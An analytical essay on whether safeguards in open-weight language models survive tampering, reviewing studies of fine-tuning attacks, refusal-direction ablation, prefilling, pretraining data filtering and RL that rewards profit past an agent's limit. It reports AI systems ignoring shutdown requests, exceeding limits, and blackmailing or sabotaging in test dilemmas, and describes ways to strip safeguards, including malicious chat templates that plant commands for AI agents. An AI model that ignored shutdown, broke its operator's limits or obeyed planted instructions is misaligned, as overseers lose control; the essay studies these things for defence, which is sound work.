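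A single trial is weak evidence about an attack that works only some of the time. If the attack succeeds in one run out of three, a researcher who tries it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries it five times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Averages can also hide a failure. The evaluation of TAR that Qi and colleagues examined gave a mean over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variants of the same fine-tuning attack on the same data. Two used the cheap method of low-rank adaptation, and both of those largely broke the defence. To see how little this affects a mean, suppose that 26 attacks leave accuracy at the guessing level of 25 per cent and two restore it to 65. The average is

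(26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 27.9 per cent

That looks like almost complete protection, but an attacker would simply use one of the two that work.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR stopped some attacks. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced very large gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. An attack that kept those first steps small avoided this problem and consistently recovered the knowledge. TAR's designers had chosen their measure of harm partly to prevent this kind of short-lived protection, but some of it apparently remained.

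Neither defence had removed what it seemed to. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The TAR model's biosecurity knowledge largely returned after training on text that the defence was supposed to leave alone, even though that text should not have taught it the missing facts. In an early version of TAR, accuracy rose from about 25 to more than 45 per cent when the evaluators put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

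Qi and colleagues recommend that claims about a model's resistance to modification resemble the claims manufacturers make for safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would specify which modifications the attacker may use and how much they may spend, and testers would then look for the worst result within those limits.

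### A search for the worst case

*TamperBench* takes this approach to defences that rely on refusal. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defences such as TAR. Each model undergoes 40 trials of each of nine attacks, for a total of about 7,560 trials. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two use harmless examples to imitate an accident, and one perturbs the activations. For each pairing of model and attack, the benchmark reports the trial that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a demanding general knowledge test by more than 10 per cent of its original value.

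Without the limit on lost capability, one fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B produced a model that looked harmful, but its knowledge score had dropped from 59 to 18 per cent.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 in the worst case, on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of them. Preliminary tests found no sign that larger models are more resistant. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

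TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the clearest effect of any of the five defences. But it also made the model much weaker. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. It lost 0.08 of that difference by not following the requested answer format and the rest by giving wrong answers.

The researchers then built 21 more defended models by applying seven defences to three base models. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on two of the base models. One of the four was SDD, which, like SEAM, is meant to degrade the model during harmful training. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one base model and had no effect on the other two.

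In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) found the same problem with TAR by measuring models throughout an attack. At intervals they multiplied a safety score (the error rate on hazardous biology questions) by a capability score, then combined the products over the whole attack. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, and its combined score of 0.145 was the lowest of 11 models. An undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, but a lead of 0.005 means very little with only 100 questions per test.

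### What partial resistance is worth

Some of the defences that failed in *TamperBench* were designed to resist weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a much milder attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples in its data. They tuned two defences against this attack and then attacked the resulting models again.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the weak attack, no defence | Harmfulness after the weak attack, tuned defence |
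|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| A version of TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Booster trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect on it. Its result on Qwen3-8B is the best in the benchmark, but under the full-strength attack every defended model still reached at least 0.82.

This would not stop a determined attacker, who would use the stronger attack, but it could protect a deployer who does not want to weaken the model. Suppose a small business fine-tunes the earning agent on its own sales correspondence, and a few of the messages happen to be deceptive. If the agent's restraint survives that much training, the developer's harness results remain a fair guide to how the customised agent will behave. After fine-tuning on harmless data alone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 without a defence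 and 0.26 with a defence called CRL.

The gain varied widely between models, and the researchers measured only refusal. To claim that an agent's restraint survives fine-tuning on innocent data, a developer would need to fine-tune the agent on several kinds of such data and rerun the hostile harnesses after each.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are designed to resist fine-tuning. Directional ablation involves no fine-tuning, so it is not among the attacks that TAR simulates, and SEAM's opposed gradients do not affect it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested directional ablation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained with each defence, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They also tested prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The table shows attack success rates on one benchmark.

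| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the model refuse more reliably when nobody had tampered with it, but gave it little protection against ablation. One would expect this if the model still has the harmful knowledge and the defence has only made it harder to retrieve by training.

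The ablation figures favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version complied. When they chose a single edit in advance by testing it on other requests, ablation still succeeded 58 per cent of the time against SEAM but only 6 per cent against TAR, barely more than with no attack.

TAR's apparent strength here may partly reflect a less capable model, since the defence lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0 to 47.4 per cent. The result also seems sensitive to the details of the experiment, as Kuo and colleagues recorded an ablation success rate of 83 per cent against TAR in a separate comparison on the same base model and benchmark. In that comparison, fine-tuning succeeded on 50.4 per cent of requests against TAR, 73.4 per cent against SEAM and 76.6 per cent with no added defence.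 SEAM therefore offered little protection even against the kind of attack it was built for, although a version trained by its original designers might have done better.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in three other models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Combining malicious system prompts with prefilling substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, as did ablating refusal. Someone who runs the model locally can combine malicious prompts with prefilling entirely through the harness. A hostile-harness test for an open-weight model should therefore include prefilling, even if the developer's hosted service doesn't allow it.

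A developer can also train against ablation. Kuo and colleagues' defence, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning), applies TAR's idea to this attack. At each training step, it computes a refusal direction for every layer, removes the one whose removal makes harmful answers most likely, and then adjusts the weights so that the edited model gets worse at giving those answers. On a small Gemma model, adding ART to SEAM reduced ablation's success rate from 80 to 64 per cent, and adding it to TAR reduced the rate from 76 to 55 per cent. Kuo and colleagues put the overall gain at 10 to 20 per cent.

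On the same small model, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation from 93 to 49 per cent, but made the model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8 per cent of the time. Combining ART with TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning to 43 per cent and that of ablation to 67 per cent. ReFAT, an earlier defence, also simulates ablation during training, and its model was one of the 21 that exceeded 0.74 in *TamperBench*.

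Each of these defences helps most against the attack its designers simulated, but an attacker can use a different one. A developer can keep adding defences, but each one may make the model less useful, and nobody can list every possible modification in advance.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning and ablation work so well because the knowledge is already in the model. A developer can try to keep it out by filtering the pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

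Their filter has two stages. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was more than 90 per cent of the collection. In the second, a small language model trained on documents labelled by experts classifies the rest, and the filter discards those classified as hazardous. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards every document that fails the first, about 8 per cent of the main collection. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

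They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text.

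This is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The original models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the attack used about 0.06 per cent as much text, and each run took around 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be obtaining the right text. They used a public collection of 24,453 documents, which cost more than $200,000 to make together with its test questions and covers only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, although nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

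The experiment has other limits. The models were weak for their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which don't show whether a model could help someone carry out a project.

A harness can also supply information that the filter removed. The filtered models performed well on the questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself if the information is searchable. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence in the study. A developer therefore needs to test a filtered model with harnesses that supply documents, even if no one modifies the weights, because a test of the bare model would miss this weakness.

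### Later tests of data filtering

Two studies from late 2026 tested how well this result holds in other settings. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially the larger models, but did not affect their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though this took more computation for larger models, across sizes from 35 million to 3 billion parameters.

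This supports using filtering to make attacks harder, but contradicts any claim that the protection is permanent. The trend with size is encouraging for developers, but the largest open-weight language models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest model in that study. Anyone with the computing power to run them also has a larger budget than the attackers in these experiments.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model on filtered data and regularly interrupted the ordinary training to adjust the weights so that medical text became harder to predict. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only with filtering before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and the comparison measured how well the models predicted text, not whether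 they could give useful help. Still, a developer who expects attackers to be limited mainly by a shortage of suitable text would value a twentyfold increase in the amount required.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed behaviour

These results concern knowledge that the model never acquired, whereas refusal training only teaches a model not to share what it knows. To undo filtering, an attacker has to find the missing facts and either train the model on them or supply them through a harness.

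O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Earlier researchers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, hoping to produce better-behaved models, but some of those models were easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these projects and found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Another is that general tendencies, such as willingness to comply, don't depend on any particular set of documents that a developer could remove.

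*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* is consistent with this. One of its three models had been pretrained for safety, and it too became substantially more harmful under attacks that required no training. The earning agent's restraint looks more like a tendency than a body of facts, so the success of *Deep Ignorance* gives little reason to expect filtering to protect it.

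## Does removing refusal also remove restraint?

The evidence that refusal can be removed cheaply comes mostly from harmful requests, whereas the earning agent's limits govern how it carries out a permitted task. That evidence applies to restraint only if removing refusal also removes those limits, which researchers have hardly tested.

Restraint might depend on the same internal mechanism as refusal, so that removing one damages the other. It might be separate and survive when refusal is removed. Or it might be separate but just as easy to train away deliberately.

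Whether restraint shares a mechanism with refusal matters most to people who modify a model for some unrelated reason. A small business might download an "uncensored" copy of the earning agent because the original kept declining to write blunt debt-collection letters, but still want the agent to stop at 1,000 dollars. If restraint and refusal share a mechanism, the business may have lost that limit without knowing it. If they are separate, the developer's harness results may still be a fair guide to the copy's behavior, although someone could still remove the limit deliberately.

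### Limits that require the agent to decline

Some of the agent's limits resemble refusals. If the harness tells it to keep earning past 1,000 dollars, it can keep to its limit only by declining. When told to shut down, however, it keeps to its limits by complying. An edit that makes a model worse at declining could therefore weaken the limit on earnings without affecting how the agent responds to shutdown, or could even make it accept shutdown more readily.

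The edit's effect on the model's adherence to the earnings limit depends on how general the refusal direction is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that they have different directions. But removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal broadly, so the categories also share a substantial component. If the model also uses that component when it declines to exceed a limit, removing it would weaken that restraint.

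There is also evidence that different kinds of refusal can be weakened separately. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examined how one of Google's small Gemma models refuses harmful requests and prompts about itself. Disabling internal features associated with the harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100 to 55 per cent, but the model still refused every prompt about itself. Disabling the features associated with prompts about itself cut refusals of those prompts to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent. The drop to 35 per cent was mostly a change of wording, since many formal refusals became softer deflections. Neither paper's categories of refusal settle the question for the earning agent, which has to decline to do more of a task it rightly accepted.

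### What else changes in an edited model

Removing refusal might also damage a model's other good conduct if refusal drew on everything the model has learned about right and wrong. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) investigated what refusal depends on and found that removing one direction cut refusal to zero in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama 3.1. In the edited OLMo-3, a simple classifier could still recognise moral content perfectly from the model's activations, and accuracy on moral judgements changed by about 2 points.

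Reblitz-Richardson also tested OLMo-3 on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, copying parts of the model's activations from one request to the other and measuring how much of the difference in refusal and in moral judgement moved with them. Copying the 16 main dimensions of moral content transferred 66 per cent of the difference in judgement but only 24 per cent of the difference in refusal. A single direction representing harm transferred 33 per cent of the difference in refusal alone. Refusal in this model seems to depend mainly on signs of harm and only a little on the model's wider moral knowledge, though with only 42 pairs the size of the gap is uncertain.

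In Llama 3.1, by contrast, refusals drew on broad moral content. Removing them lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60.4 per cent, while removing random directions left it at about 75. The side effects of removing refusal may therefore depend on the model.

This evidence concerns judgement, but an agent can judge an action to be wrong and still take it. Earning more than 1,000 dollars also isn't wrong in itself, so an agent that keeps to that limit is following an instruction or a trained habit. An edit could destroy the habit and leave the agent's ability to recognise harm intact.

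*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested a task closer to ordinary work, using two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, and publicly available copies already edited to remove refusals. Each version played the research director of a fund and used the same analysts' reports to predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall. Over 18 weeks of data, with five attempts at each decision, each version made 5,400 decisions, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between an original and its edited copy was a side effect of the edit.

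| Measure | Change in Gemma 4 | Change in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Share of predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

The rise in optimism is the most reliable of these results. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, and it appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. Qwen3 followed the format instructions equally well before and after the edit, so a general loss of competence doesn't explain its changes. The two models' confidence also shifted in opposite directions, which suggests that the edit didn't merely make both bolder.

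But the experiment used one task, one role and edited copies from a single supplier, whose method is not fully public. It also gave the models no limit to break, so it didn't measure restraint. An optimistic earning agent might take bigger risks with its money and still stop at exactly 1,000 dollars. The results do show that removing refusal can change how a model makes decisions on a permitted task, so it is unsafe to assume that restraint survives.

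Ablation may have wider side effects in models that reason at length before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but that a single direction separated refusal from general ability less cleanly than in earlier chat models.

### Effects on actions

The nearest evidence about conduct comes from *Behavior Beyond Text*, by Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026). They gave five open-weight models tools for work in finance, healthcare, education and law, and used fixed rules to check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions. Some of these actions, such as going ahead without a required approval, resemble breaches of the earning agent's limits.

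Even without any edit, a refusal in chat did not reliably predict what the models did with tools. They made unsafe tool calls on 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

The researchers then removed a refusal direction from each model. The table shows the effect on harmful requests in three of them.

| Model | Refused in chat | Called a tool | Unsafe share of those calls |
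|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 13.5% → 23% | 89% → 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 42.5% → 47% | 77% → 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 59% → 37% | 78% → 64% |

In Command R, the edit halved refusals in chat and made the model use its tools more often. The share of prompts that led to unsafe calls rose from 12 to 18 per cent because the model made more calls, but a smaller share of its calls were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly controls whether a model acts and has less influence on how safely it acts. An earning agent already acts all the time, so removing refusal might leave its restraint largely intact if the finding extends to permitted tasks.

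The evidence that removing refusal also removes restraint is thin. Qwen3 refused more often after the edit, so the researchers had not removed its refusal. Only Command R's refusal direction passed a standard check that removing it barely changes replies to harmless prompts. Command R called a tool on just 27 of 200 harmful prompts before the edit and 46 afterwards.

### Training the limits away

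Someone who wants the limits gone doesn't have to rely on side effects, because they can train the agent on its own task. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training makes an attempt more or less likely depending on its advantage, which compares its reward with those of other attempts at the same task:

A = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose the reward is the number of dollars earned, and four attempts earn 800, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,600. The mean is 1,100 and the standard deviation is 300, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the attempt that broke the $1,000 limit much more likely and the two that stopped at the limit somewhat less likely. A business that only wanted a more profitable agent could accidentally remove the agent's restraint this way.

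The result depends on the reward. If only the first 1,000 dollars count, the attempts score 800, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000. The last three each have an advantage of +0.58, so training no longer favours going over the limit, but it doesn't discourage it either.

The agent also has to exceed the limit occasionally for this process to reinforce that behaviour. If it overshoots in 1 per cent of attempts, it will do so about ten times in 1,000. An agent that never overshoots would be harder to corrupt by accident, but someone trying to corrupt it could use a hostile harness to produce the first few overshoots.

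Published experiments show that reinforcement learning can weaken safeguards during tool use, although they measure harm, not restraint. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied models trained for the harmless task of searching for information. The trained models usually turned harmful requests into harmless searches. But when a simple trigger made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their queries was up to 68.6 per cent lower than the original models'. An evaluator who didn't use the trigger could have missed this drop.

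Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Bait* that a deliberate attack can cost as little as 20 dollars. They used a commercial training service to reward harmful answers. Such training raised the harmfulness score of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 0.17 to 67.69 on one benchmark and from 0.25 to 79.20 on another. The model also gave harmful help with a kind of cyberattack that didn't appear in the training data.

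This doesn't show that 20 dollars would remove the earning agent's limits. The reward in that experiment depended on individual answers, whereas one attempt at earning money might take hours and hundreds of calls to the model. But an attacker might need fewer attempts to teach the agent one simple habit, such as ignoring its target. There appears to be no published estimate of what it costs to train away an agent's restraint.

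Huang and colleagues also propose a defence in which the training service mixes deliberately harmful answers with the model's own and checks whether the customer's reward function prefers them. If it does, the service reverses the reward. Someone who trains downloaded weights on their own hardware can skip this check.

The effect of training seems to depend heavily on what it rewards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to reward some models for insecure code or inaccurate advice and others for the opposite. The models rewarded for good answers never showed misalignment. The paper also describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that was trained similarly but without any safety data, and it still refused some requests. Some of a model's caution may therefore come from outside its safety training and could survive an attack on that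 training.

### How widely trained conduct carries over

Whether a modification that targets refusal also affects restraint may also depend on how the model learned the two behaviors. A developer could train the earning agent on thousands of examples of stopping at 1,000 dollars, or try to give it a general character that respects its operator's limits.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and broad training. It tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an agent could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3 per cent.

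Another set of examples, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, did as well with 3 million tokens of training text as the earlier dilemmas did with 85 million. Training on it also led to better results on a separate, broader audit. This suggests that training the earning agent on the 1,000-dollar limit might improve its score on that limit without making it more likely to accept shutdown.

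Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was not trying to undo them. A profit-seeking deployer might reward the conduct that the earlier training discouraged.

Anthropic was more pessimistic in December. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because the May results concern a few methods that worked unusually well.

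Poor generalisation would make restraint less reliable in new harnesses, but it might also limit the damage from removing refusal. Restraint that is part of a broad character might hold up better in new harnesses, though a single modification could damage the whole character. These are conjectures, because Anthropic's experiments tried to improve conduct and did not test what else changes when refusal is removed.

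Models with the same safety training may also respond differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. A test on one open-weight model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if their developers used the same examples of restraint.

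Filtering the pretraining data does little to help here. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes whole technical fields, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusal.

Adding training text may work better than removing it. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AI systems behaving well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that training text about AI can shape a model's alignment. Such training might make the earning agent behave better initially, but someone with the weights can add training text too.

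### A direct test on the earning agent

No published study appears to have measured stopping, resource acquisition or acceptance of shutdown in the same model before and after someone removed its refusal. Existing methods would make such a test fairly easy to build. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a shutdown request into the record of a task in progress and observe what the model does next. They ran 63,000 such tests on seven models and gave each model a way to verify that the request was genuine.

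One of the seven was the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, which failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 per cent on another. Young has already removed much of this model's refusal, so running the shutdown tests on his edited version would be a natural first experiment.

A fuller experiment would compare several versions of the earning agent, again using simulated money.

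| Version of the agent | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Original | How often the agent normally breaks its limits |
| Refusal direction removed | Whether removing refusal weakens restraint |
| Random direction removed | How much a similar edit disturbs the agent |
| Trained to answer harmful requests | Whether removing refusal by fine-tuning has the same effect |
| Fine-tuned on harmless text | How much any further fine-tuning changes its conduct |
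| Rewarded for all earnings | Whether training for profit removes the limits |
| Rewarded only up to 1,000 dollars | How much of that effect comes from the reward |

The evaluator should first check that each modification worked as intended. The two versions with refusal removed should answer harmful requests, and every version should still be able to earn money. The evaluator should also report, among the runs that reach the earnings limit, how often each version breaks it.

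Some tests should start every version of the model from the same recorded history. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) used this design to compare a base model with fine-tuned versions, and one kind of fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour by 16.3 percentage points. For the earning agent, each version could receive the same record up to the point where the balance reaches 1,000 dollars, followed by an instruction from the harness to continue. Complete runs are also necessary, because a modified agent may get into situations that the original never reaches.

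The shutdown test needs to include false requests as well as genuine ones. Biyani and colleagues hid unverifiable shutdown requests in files that the models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen3.8-27B never stopped. An edited agent that obeyed every such message would score perfectly on genuine requests, but anyone who could add text to its input could shut it down.

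Technical differences between the copies can produce false results. Fafuła found that one edited model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, and had to discard the data and run that part again. The evaluator should therefore confirm that every version receives exactly the same text. The evaluator should also repeat each edit several times from different random starting points, because the starting point strongly affected Young's results.

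The number of runs matters too. Suppose the original agent breaks a limit in 5 per cent of runs and the edited one in 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator needs roughly

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 431

independent runs of each version. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

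If removing the refusal direction made the agent break its limits far more often than removing a random direction, that would suggest that refusal and restraint share a mechanism. If the two edits had similar effects but a little training to pursue profit made the agent break its limits, restraint would be separate from refusal and easy to train away. The evaluator should record the failure rate as spending on training rises, to supply the missing estimate of what removing restraint costs. If the agent still kept its limits after expensive training, that would be evidence that restraint can survive modification, at least by the methods tested.

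The evaluator should report results for each limit separately, because one may fail while another holds. Removing refusal could make the agent more willing to exceed the 1,000-dollar limit when told to, but have little effect on whether it accepts shutdown. On both sets of programming tasks, most of the models that ignored a shutdown request kept working without explicitly refusing or postponing it.

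## Who modifies weights and who only builds harnesses?

The value of passing a hostile-harness test depends on who runs the model, what they want from it and which weights they use. The total harm that better restraint prevents depends on how many deployers run modified weights and how much damage those deployers do.

### Deployers who leave the weights alone

Suppose a careless deployer downloads the earning agent and runs it in a loop. They want it to stop at 1,000 dollars but forget to write a stopping condition. The agent's having passed hostile-harness tests is most useful to this deployer, who doesn't want to get around its limits. It gives less assurance if their harness applies a kind of pressure that the developer never tried, or if the loop runs far longer than the tests did.

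Even this deployer may not be running the same weights that the developer tested. Many people use a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan of 175,108 self-hosted model servers left open to the internet. Of the formats it recorded, 72 per cent stored weights in 4 bits and only 19 per cent in 16. Compression changes the weights, even though nobody does it to weaken the model's restraint, so the developer should run the hostile harnesses around the compressed versions too.

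An ambitious deployer wants more than 1,000 dollars but doesn't want a modified model, perhaps because it might work less well or because company policy forbids it. They can raise the limit if they are entitled to. Otherwise, they may in effect search for a hostile harness by rewording the instructions, adding a second agent to urge the first one on, and keeping whichever harness earns the most. The model's pass will probably hold if the developer searched harder for such a harness than the deployer is willing to.

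Some deployers already use system prompts to try to stop models from refusing requests. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with a standard system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only the prompts that servers disclosed.

Other deployers get past refusals by switching to a different model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case from July, when the AI company was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and wanted language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the official release of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the credentials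 in the log from leaving the company.

The investigators had a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals, and they got what they needed without modifying any weights. The company added that its experience wasn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The company doesn't say whether GLM-5.2 was more willing to help or whether the obstacle had been the providers' filters, which are absent when someone runs a model locally. If the filters were the obstacle, a deployer in the same position doesn't need a model with its refusals removed.

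### Customers of a hosting company and outsiders

A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can build any harness but can't change the weights. They can rely on a pass as much as they could with a closed model if the company runs the version the developer tested, but they have no reliable way to check that it does.

Until recently, hosting companies rarely offered modified models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one among the 529 models available in October 2025 through a service that resells access to many companies' models. Some companies did sell access to modified models directly. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) describes one that commissioned a modified version of a Mistral model and sold access to it alongside mainstream models.

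Around the start of September 2026, an American startup began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that it had modified to remove refusal. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertised the model for offensive cyber work, testing systems for weaknesses and testing agents. A spokesperson said the model would still not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

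The startup does not offer the weights for download, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). It runs the model itself, so a buyer needs neither the skill to modify GLM-5.3 nor the hardware to run it. These customers have no more control than other users of hosted models, but if the original GLM-5.3 passes a restraint test, that result is almost no evidence about the modified model they are using.

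An outsider may attack someone else's agent, as the fraudster with the false invoice does. If the victim runs the original model and the developer's tests included planted instructions, a pass is very useful to them. Hugging Face's investigators were also exposed to this kind of attack, because the log they gave GLM-5.2 contained commands an attacker had written.

About 48 per cent of the servers in SentinelLABS's scan advertised that their models could call tools. The owners of many exposed servers set no password, so an outsider can give the model instructions directly instead of hiding them in a document. If the harness imposes no limits either, the model's own training may be the only thing that stops it from following those instructions.

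### Adversaries who run modified models

An unskilled adversary can't modify a model but can download a copy that someone else has modified. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of these models, which complied with 80.0 per cent of them on average. Five unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent. The smaller modified models sometimes matched the compliance rates of much larger ones. These figures include partial compliance, and Sokhansanj did not test whether the answers would work in practice.

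A pass by the original model gives almost no assurance against an adversary who modifies its weights. Their limits are their hardware and the ability of the model it can run. Garcia and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the modified models they catalogued had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a home computer. Models this small may comply with a request for a hard task but be unable to do it, like the ablated Llama in Kothamasu's experiment.

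Ready-made copies can also harm the person who downloads them. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports that a scan of 3,273,389 public model repositories found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The uploaders had presented all five as "uncensored", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two contained a hidden Windows program that steals passwords and gives an attacker control of the computer. The other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script.

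The attackers did this through the chat template, without needing to alter the weights. The template is a small script that comes with the model file and formats each prompt before the model receives it. It is part of the harness, so anyone who downloaded one of these models also got a hostile harness. A developer could include such templates when testing whether an agent resists planted instructions.

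The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, because loading the files did nothing by itself. The user also had to paste a command the model printed or have given an agent permission to run commands. The two models with the hidden program had no working trigger until November 26, the day before Düzgün published the findings. By November 29 the site had disabled all five, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that another service still offered an identical copy of one of the files.

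Five malicious models in more than 3 million is a tiny proportion, and people who avoid "uncensored" models can also download malware. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a fake copy of an OpenAI release contained malware. The copy showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the number. Still, the November attackers evidently expected people looking for "uncensored" models to be easy targets. Unskilled users who download a modified model take on a risk of malware that people who can modify an official copy avoid.

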